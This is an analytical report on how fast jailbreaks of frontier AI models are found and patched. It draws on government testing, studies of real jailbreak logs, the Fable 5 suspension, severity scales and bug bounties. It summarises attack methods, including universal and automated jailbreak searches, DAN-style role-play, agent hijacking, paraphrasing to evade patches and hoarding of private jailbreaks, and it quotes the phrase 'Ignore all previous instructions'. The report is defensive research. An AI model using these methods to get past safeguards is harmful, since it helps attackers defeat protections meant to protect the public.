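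Fable 5 may have been especially well defended that week. Anthropic had restored access to it on July 1 with its new cyber classifier in place, according to the network security company F5 (2026). Other Anthropic and OpenAI models also held up, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

### What AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI had jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol several times before FAR.AI tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, with no apparent loss of capability.

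AISI had far more help than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI let it read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that enforces it, and see immediately how the classifiers had judged each message. An outsider would have to infer all this from which requests failed. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer the same experts would have taken without this access, so "within hours" is best read as a lower limit on the time a skilled outsider would need.

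The difference in access explains only part of the gap between AISI and FAR.AI. FAR.AI deliberately excluded what it calls dynamic attacks, which change in response to the target's replies. It used fixed combinations of known techniques, so it couldn't have found a jailbreak that requires a new idea or many rounds of adjustment. FAR.AI's rules would have excluded most of the automated searches in the laboratory studies, including PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo.

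FAR.AI tested the model the week after launch, by which time OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. FAR.AI's result is consistent with those fixes having worked. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which implies that it thought the fixes worked better against the jailbreaks it had reported than against others of the same kind.

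The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. FAR.AI later tested its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200. A price of more than $14,200 for a cheap public search therefore doesn't mean a skilled attacker would have to pay nearly that much.

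OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 was far larger than FAR.AI's search. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on A100 chips. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost $700,000, roughly 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards set to monitor but not block, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, almost exactly its normal score. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% in the first round of testing and none after further fixes, though the zero applies only to that one jailbreak.

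OpenAI also gave four private testing companies similar inside access from June 3, and says that before launch it fixed everything they found. But AISI found universal jailbreaks in each of its rounds. AISI may have found some of these before OpenAI made its fixes, because the efforts probably overlapped. Still, the results give developers little reason to assume that a large automated search will find everything a small expert team would. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

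### Models released since September 2026

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries per success on average, up from between two and three. The extra tries would frustrate a person typing prompts by hand but would barely slow down a program.

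The real effect could be larger or smaller, because successes aren't independent and OpenAI also runs classifiers around Astra. The company reruns the jailbreaks it found in earlier testing periods to check that they stay blocked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company ran new automated searches with its latest attack programs. Rerunning old jailbreaks can catch a fix that has stopped working, but only the new searches can indicate how many unseen jailbreaks remain. A refusal rate doesn't measure how long those searches took to succeed.

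F5 scores a wider range of models. In its August 2026 index, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which matches FAR.AI's results. A later ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models. Grok's developer may have closed much of its gap within months, which would support FAR.AI's view that the weaker companies only need to adopt defences that others already use. But F5's index doesn't give the time or money an attacker would need. Grok 4.5 also improved on Grok 4.3 in biology but was still cheap to break in other subjects, so Grok 4.7's improvement needs to be tested separately in each subject.

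### From a first find to a rate

The table converts the published results into rates, assuming that attackers keep finding jailbreaks at the same pace. It counts a working week as 35 hours.

| Test | Effort per universal jailbreak | Rate if the pace held |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier model, biology | 10 minutes | 210 per expert per week |
| AISI, later model, biology | over 7 hours | under 5 per expert per week |
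| AISI, GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 hours | about 6 per expert per week |
| Public challenge, 2025 | about 3,700 hours | 1 per person in two years |
| AISI, automated search, 2026 | $210 to $330, after months of development | 3 to 5 per $1,000 |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 | $58 | 17 per $1,000 |
| FAR.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 3 to 4 per $1,000 |
| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | under 1 per $14,200 |

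Converting such a figure into λ also requires knowing how much effort attackers put in. The earlier example of one find every 7 hours uses AISI's time for the later model and assumes that someone is always searching, which would take about five full-time experts. A single full-time expert would find about five jailbreaks a week. If the developer closed each one in 24 hours, the model would have no open jailbreaks about 49% of the time, compared with 3% in the earlier example. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people with AISI's skills are attacking a given model, so λ could be well above or below the rate in either case.

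A single timing is also weak evidence about the average. If discoveries come at random and the first takes 7 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 2 to 280 hours. FAR.AI's prices for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more reliable in this respect because they average over 63 and 18 jailbreaks. But those jailbreaks draw on the same 67 building blocks, so a patch that made one popular block useless might stop dozens of them at once. Counting each jailbreak separately would exaggerate how much work the developer has to do.

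Attackers may also find jailbreaks faster after the first one, because they have already learned how the safeguards work. AISI's automated search took months of work before its first success, but once it was running it cost only a few hundred dollars per classifier. OpenAI similarly observes that its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. Davies says his team has responded to every improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks, which corresponds to a positive value of a, the attackers' improvement per patch cycle.

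The pace may instead slow, because attackers find the easiest jailbreaks first and the developer then blocks them. How much it slows depends on patch coverage.

AISI's work on GPT-5.6 comes closest to measuring this directly, because the same team attacked the same model again after each set of fixes. Over several weeks of testing, the team kept finding universal jailbreaks despite the fixes, often within hours. If each round took longer than the last, the fixes were reducing λ even against an attacker who was learning. If the times stayed the same, the fixes were only keeping pace with the attacker's learning. OpenAI hasn't published the time each round took, so we can't tell which happened.

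## What logs of real jailbreak attempts show

The experts and programs in timed tests search as hard as they can, but most people who jailbreak models probably don't. The rate at which attackers find jailbreaks, λ, could therefore be much lower in practice than those tests suggest. Public records of real attempts show jailbreaks changing slowly. But the best records cover 2023, when people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and nothing comparable is public for 2026.

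### How long early prompts lasted

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The title refers to DAN, an early role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT.

The researchers sorted the prompts by wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger families circulated for 208 days on average. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days.

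A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also tested prompts on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the larger families succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even simple arithmetic when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard.

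The patch stopped a lot, but three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time. When the researchers used software to paraphrase prompts from the larger families, average success rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. It usually took fewer than ten paraphrases to find one that did better than the original, though even the best method didn't bring success rates back to their spring levels.

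Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, and only 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The most prolific account shared 36 prompts in 250 days, or about one a week. Laboratory searches can find a jailbreak in minutes.

### JailbreaksOverTime

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly this kind of change makes a detector out of date. AI companies' own traffic would have been the best data, but privacy restrictions ruled it out, so the researchers built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages covering February to December 2023. The harmless messages came from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Peng and colleagues also used.

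About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection. The other 3,000 simulate what people might have used, based on archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts at random. Half the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured prompts that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They then attached a different harmful request to each prompt.

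The researchers trained the detector, a small language model, on the first month of data, using labels checked by people. They then ran it unchanged on the next nine months, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. Each week the current detector labelled the new messages as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers added these to the training data as if every label were correct. For comparison, they retrained another detector each week on correct labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version missed when it wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless messages.

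| Detector | Missed over the whole test | Missed in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.3% | not reported |

Self-training, which means retraining the detector on its own labels, worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. The old detector became less confident about newer prompts but still classified most of them correctly. Each week's labels were therefore nearly all accurate, and retraining on them prepared the detector for the next small change. If a completely new kind of jailbreak had appeared, the detector would probably have labelled it harmless and then trained on that wrong label.

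In the last month of data, retraining monthly gave the same result as retraining weekly, so a developer facing attackers like these could have taken weeks over each update with almost no loss in performance. The quality of the first detector mattered more. When it had only one week of checked labels to learn from, monthly self-training missed 4.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.5% without retraining, even with three times as many false positives allowed.

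The dataset probably makes detection too easy. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from only 74 different prompts, so each appears about 40 times on average with different requests attached. Much of the change over time therefore reflects which known prompts were popular. Piet and colleagues also studied only human-written, single-message universal jailbreaks and assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector.

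When the researchers tested the detector on prompts from two automated searches, GCG and AutoDAN, it caught only 12% and 9% of them, respectively. A second system, which they call active monitoring, caught 59% and 40%. It takes a message that produced a harmful reply, replaces the request with ten other harmful ones and checks whether the model answers those too. It therefore recognises a jailbreak by its effect rather than its wording. But it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

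### Other evidence of slow change

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) disputes that an escalating arms race exists. In 2.2 million conversations, the researchers found mostly negligible differences between jailbreak attempts and ordinary messages on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. In the one dataset that allowed comparison over time, users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers conclude that the limits of human ingenuity constrain jailbreaks while defences keep improving.

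Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software scored both the user's and the model's words as toxic, so an obscene story could count even though a polite request for a weapon recipe might not. They also call the balance fragile, because ordinary users could copy a more sophisticated attack that researchers had published. Automated search could also upset the balance, since a program doesn't have the same limits as people.

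The most popular techniques have also changed little. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the attack conversations used impersonation or fictional scenarios, the same broad approach as DAN.

### Automated and manual attempts on the same challenges

Dreadnode, a security company, runs the website Crucible, where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Many of the challenges involve getting a model to reveal a secret, so the results cover prompt injection and other attacks as well as jailbreaks.

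Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Within the automated group, users who automated all their attempts succeeded 76.9% of the time, and those who mixed automated and manual sessions succeeded 63.1% of the time. These rates count each user's overall result on each challenge, while about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

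Automation was rare. The paper variously puts it at 5.2% of users, 5.2% of attacks and 3–5% of users. The 5.2% figure matches the share of user-and-challenge pairs that involved any automation (347 of about 6,600). Crucible supplied example code for automating attempts, so logs from ordinary chatbots probably reflect human speed even more.

Successful automated efforts took a median of 11.6 minutes and successful manual ones 1.5 minutes, counting from the first attempt and including any breaks. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write programs for challenges they can solve by hand in a minute, so the automated times come mostly from harder challenges. The difference therefore doesn't show that people are faster at the same task.

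The gap in success rates also doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Someone who tried three prompts and gave up counts as a manual failure, while someone who wrote a program was probably more skilled and determined. The researchers first labeled sessions with ten or fewer attempts as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so the categories partly reflect persistence. For unclear cases they used two AI judges, which disagreed considerably. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881.

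The study doesn't provide a reliable number of queries per success for automated attacks, because its counts are inconsistent. It reports 868 automated sessions with an average of 472.5 attempts each, which would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset.

### What is public for 2026

No AI company or outside researcher appears to have published 2026 jailbreak traffic in a form that would let anyone repeat Piet and colleagues' measurement. No one seems to have published an estimate of how many criminals use automated search, either.

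The most direct evidence comes from prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from criminals' computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Biasini (2026) analysed these logs in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that simple manual tactics were enough to get past the safeguards. Criminals who can succeed that way have little reason to set up a program to search for jailbreaks.

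Security companies that monitor criminal forums report some movement towards automation. Bitsight studied forums, private messages and code repositories from July 2025 to July 2026. It describes early jailbreak activity as noisy and often unsuccessful, and found users moving to automatic retries, tests across several models and repeatable workflows. These are components of an automated search, but the people discussing them may not have got them to work.

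Anthropic reported banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. This can't be converted into a rate of jailbreaks, because one account may have used several jailbreaks or none, and the count includes only accounts Anthropic caught.

Criminals can also pay others to search for jailbreaks. Group-IB reports jailbreak services selling for $50 to $200 a month, and Rapid7 says such products matter more for their ease of use than for their technical elegance. A seller with many subscribers has good reason to replace a blocked jailbreak quickly, so a few people running search programs could supply many criminals. But some of the jailbreaks on sale may not work. ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, from June 2026, describes the jailbreaks discussed on criminal forums and channels only as "alleged", including some for Claude models released that month. All four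 of these security firms sell protection against such threats, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger.

### Why the records may understate the speed of change

Public collections miss the jailbreaks that people keep to themselves. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to spread from Reddit or Discord to prompt-sharing websites. One family that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Its users had asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A May 2026 article in The Indian Express reports that some people still hoard new jailbreaks so that companies won't patch them. Flashpoint, another security company, says that criminals now do much of their AI work in closed systems that defenders can't observe.

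Hoarding therefore biases public records towards the jailbreaks that people least minded losing. It also makes those records understate τ, the mean time that a jailbreak stays open. If a developer patched that Discord family within a day of its appearance on a public website, the recorded patch latency would be one day, but the true latency would be at least 110 days.

Labelling errors can also hide changes in jailbreaks over time. A detector trained on older jailbreaks is most likely to miss unfamiliar ones, which then go into the log as harmless. Measurements based on those labels will understate the change. Human labels vary too, because people define jailbreaks differently. Piet and colleagues discarded about two thirds of the prompts they took from Shen and colleagues' collection, mainly because those prompts weren't universal jailbreaks.

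Jailbreaks may also have changed slowly because the old ones still worked. The prompts in Shen and colleagues' tests worked almost as well in June 2023 as in March, so people who used them had little reason to write new ones. Piet and colleagues' data end in late December, seven weeks after the November version that blocked most of those prompts. Their study therefore mostly covers a period when old jailbreaks still worked, and it can't show how quickly attackers would respond to a developer who patched every week.

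Attackers may change their prompts when model updates force them to. The average length of shared jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. But longer prompts weren't clearly more successful, so people may only have been trying harder.

Attackers in 2026 have other ways to avoid having to find new jailbreaks faster than developers patch them. According to The Indian Express, companies deliberately leave some loopholes open because closing them would also block legitimate work such as testing a network's defences. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) reports that developers regularly patch jailbreak prompts, but that criminals also use stolen accounts, run open models themselves or buy tools made for cybercrime. As long as those alternatives are good enough, logs from the best-defended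 models will show little about how fast attackers could find new jailbreaks.

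## How long developers have taken to fix jailbreaks

How often attackers need a new jailbreak depends on how quickly developers fix the old ones. Developers publish few dates, and the fix times they have given range from one business day to several months. Most of these figures cover only part of the process, which involves learning that the jailbreak exists, judging how serious it is, building a patch and deploying it. A developer can be fast at one of these stages and slow at another.

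### Anthropic's rapid-response process

Building a patch can take a few hours. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's safeguards against people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can retrain a classifier on machine-written variations of the jailbreak, as Peng and colleagues did. Making the new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another one to two hours, but deployment can add days.

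Anthropic says it can often complete this kind of response in 1 to 10 days. Training and evaluation would take about 11% of a one-day response and 1% of a ten-day one, so faster training would barely shorten the total. When an attack exposes a fundamental weakness, the company expects to need weeks to months, because it may have to develop a new kind of defence. It chooses a response based on how widely known the jailbreak is, how broadly and how well it works, and how many resources a fix would need and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users.

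Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier classifier. It trained the new classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, because developers have to block future attacks using examples of past ones. But the people who wrote the newer prompts weren't responding to the new classifier. False positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse this by adding harmless biology examples to the training data.

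From this evidence, Anthropic forecast that a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak for CBRN questions would be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. In the simple model of random discoveries, that corresponds to a λτ of about 0.11 to 0.22. The forecast would be consistent with a new public jailbreak every 4.5 to 9.5 days if each fix took one day, or every 45 to 95 days if each took ten. It therefore depends as much on how rarely people publish such jailbreaks as on how fast Anthropic fixes them.

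The forecast also excludes private jailbreaks. Anthropic thought a malicious user was unlikely to find one long before bounty hunters and public jailbreakers did. That may be true of most attackers, but a private jailbreak could go unfixed for months without affecting the forecast.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

These figures from 2025 describe a process and an expectation. The best-documented real case came a year later, and it involved the US government.

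Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. By the end of the week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing, had reported a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about the models with senior officials that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

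The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

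Over roughly the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

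The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the model may still provide some information in a very small fraction of cases, though not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why the 18 days don't measure engineering time

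The controls were lifted 18 days after the government's order. During that time, officials also reviewed the evidence, Anthropic tested rival models and both sides agreed on terms. Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready. If training and evaluating it took under three hours, as in the 2025 process, that work took up less than 1% of the 18 days. It could have taken much longer if the problem was harder.

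The starting date is also uncertain. According to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said the government acted only after it decided that Anthropic hadn't done enough to fix the problem. This implies that Anthropic had some warning before June 12, but its statement that evening suggests it was still working out which report had prompted the order. If Sacks is right, the company took more than 18 days to respond.

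The public could have used the jailbreak for at most about three days, because the model was suspended on June 12. But the suspension also cut off every customer, and Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic calls the flaw minor because the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the jailbreak minor at most and the government's response outsized, though it acknowledges that Techzine knew few of the specifics.

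Some specialists who support export controls on AI also objected, mainly because the order was so broad. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out", since it stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research.

The government held that Anthropic had left a security problem unresolved, and Sacks expected officials to lift the restrictions once the company added safeguards. Officials didn't publish their evidence, so the government's view is hard to assess, but they had reasonable grounds for caution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Three days after release, officials had had little time to learn whether the technique could also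 give users access to those abilities.

Anthropic later concluded that it couldn't. Its published comparison only partly supports this, because it shows that other models can find the vulnerabilities Amazon happened to find, but not how the technique would perform on harder ones. CAISI's researchers could have checked this more thoroughly, and Anthropic says they found both sets of safeguards extraordinarily strong.

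A separate claim about Fable 5 remains disputed. Shortly after the release, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that appeared to show the model giving useful information on cyberattacks, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, saying that some answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company's review of recent traffic found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous material.

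The two sides disagree partly about what "jailbreak" means. An attacker who persuades a model to continue after it has refused has defeated its safety training, which is one of the safeguards. Anthropic counts an attack as a true jailbreak only if it also gets past the core protections and gives meaningful help with something dangerous. The company denies that there was anything to fix, so this case provides no fix time.

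### OpenAI's one-business-day fix

The fastest fix on record involved more than a jailbreak. In July 2025, CAISI's specialists tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. They found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets the agent to follow their instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access during that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

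CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This was easier than patching an ordinary jailbreak because the testers already worked with the company, so their report reached the right people. They also had a working attack, so OpenAI had little reason to dispute the report. The attack depended on several flaws in sequence, and fixing any one of them was enough to stop it. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it also made the agent harder to hijack, which would be the change most like fixing a jailbreak.

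### Repeated rounds with the UK institute

From May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August, AISI worked with OpenAI to find universal jailbreaks of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, an average of about one a week.

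In response to the reports, OpenAI retrained classifiers against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found by hand and by automated search. It also changed the product's engineering and corrected how it enforced its policies. Some of the problems were configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, so more classifier training would not have fixed them.

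OpenAI doesn't say how long each fix took, but it says that towards the end of the rounds, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and triggered many moderation flags along the way. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers and let them read its safety monitors' reasoning. Ordinary attackers would have had neither advantage, and OpenAI would probably have banned them before they succeeded. In the model's terms, the weekly fixes had lowered λ for ordinary attackers. But in 2026, AISI was again finding universal jailbreaks within hours, in a later model, GPT-5.6.

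### The public record by stage

The table divides the cases into the four stages. It covers unanswered reports too, so it includes the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper emailed to xAI in October 2025.

| Case | Learning of the flaw | Judging it | Building the fix | Deploying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stated process, 2025 | No time given | No time given | Under 3 hours, including evaluation | Days in some cases |
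| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI reported it immediately | One business day for this and both later stages | Included | Included |
| OpenAI's rounds with AISI, 2025 | About one report a week | Meetings about once a week | No time given | No time given |
| Email to xAI, 2025 | October 2025 | Automated reply only | No known fix | No known fix |
| Fable 5, 2026 | By June 12 | About two weeks of joint review | No time given | July 1, the day after the government lifted controls |

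No case has a published date for the jailbreak's first successful use, so the full time from first use to fix is unknown. The two companies with usable figures are also the two that run reporting programmes, and they chose which cases to describe. A more typical jailbreak may keep working for much longer. "Ignore all previous instructions", for example, worked for 22 months.

For developers that respond to jailbreaks, building a classifier appears to be the quickest stage of the response. Halving Anthropic's training time would save 20 minutes, much less than saving a day in deployment or in agreeing on how severe the jailbreak is.

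### The safety margin and false positives

A developer can also release a fix sooner by blocking too much at first and narrowing the block later. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 from the start, making the classifier's safety margin much wider than for any of its earlier models.

When Fable 5 came out, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. This was before the patch made the classifier stricter.

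According to a list Anthropic has published, its cyber classifiers should block requests for malware or for help breaking into systems, but allow debugging, secure coding and the repair of known flaws. Some lower-risk tasks fall between these groups, such as scanning public systems or finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic doesn't consider these tasks very dangerous but blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin. The behaviour in Amazon's report was close to routine defensive work, so a classifier broad enough to catch it was likely to block some ordinary programmers' requests too.

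Narrowing a block takes much longer than imposing one. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. It released the new version on August 7, which was 59 days after launch, including the suspension. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

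The time to patch a jailbreak therefore depends on what counts as a patch. A broad block may be in place within days, while a version that doesn't affect most harmless users may take two months. Anthropic set no date for reducing the false positives from its June cyber patch.

Anthropic faced a related complaint that Fable 5, at launch, limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling users. The company apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible. A spokesperson warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats. Visible blocks are fairer to honest users, who can then rephrase a question or choose another model, but they also help an automated search, which improves fastest with exact information about which attempts failed.

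### How severity ratings set priorities

Developers can't treat every jailbreak as equally urgent. In July 2026, after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

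The total of a jailbreak's scores on the scale's four measures sets its level. Graders may raise that level if, for instance, the jailbreak produces one exceptionally dangerous result or becomes more dangerous when combined with another unfixed flaw, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak lets an attacker do no more than existing tools already allow (a capability gain of zero), the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

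Anthropic says Amazon's technique in the Fable 5 case gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models, so under that rule it would presumably have rated CJS-0. The government treated the same finding as a reason to restrict Fable 5. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but they would still have needed evidence to settle the disagreement.

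A jailbreak's capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. A developer may therefore give a jailbreak lower priority without having fixed it, because rival models have caught up.

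The discoverability score gives zero to a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential and full marks to one that is already public. This makes sense for triage, since more people can use a public jailbreak. But it also gives researchers an incentive to publish, because one who reports privately may wait longer for a fix than one who posts the jailbreak online. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some frustrated researchers already publish flaws to force a quick response.

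Version 1.0 of the Frontier Model Forum's framework, published in November 2026 and open for comment until December 21, closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It scores four similar components from zero to three and groups them into severity and likelihood. As in the draft, capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the final rating, which runs from low to critical. A jailbreak scores three for scope only if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. Tom's Hardware compares the framework to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

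The Forum's score for ease of discovery comes closest to measuring attack speed. A jailbreak scores zero if finding it takes special access or a lot of money or computing power, and three if anyone can look it up. If automated searches needed less money or computing power, the jailbreaks they find would therefore score higher, even if the jailbreaks themselves hadn't changed.

Kumari describes the ratings as a way for developers to decide which flaws to fix first. The ratings don't by themselves determine how fast developers fix them. Anthropic promises immediate measures only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is actively using to cripple a power grid. Both scales cover only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's draft but want developers to agree on similar ratings for other catastrophic risks.

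### Bug bounties and reporting channels

A severity rating can only help once a developer knows about the jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to have a team watch its main submission channels around the clock. That should mean reports are read sooner, particularly those that arrive at night or on a weekend, but it can't help with jailbreaks that nobody submits.

Companies encourage people to report flaws by offering payments called bug bounties. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak, with more money for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. It calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours, the average for the four people who eventually got answers to all eight questions in its public challenge.

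The company recognised that criminals might pay more, and it hired outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access credentials. At $200 a month, the top price that Group-IB found for criminal jailbreak services, a seller with 130 subscribers would earn $26,000 in one month. Most such services probably don't offer anything as difficult as a universal CBRN jailbreak, but a seller can keep charging until someone fixes the vulnerability.

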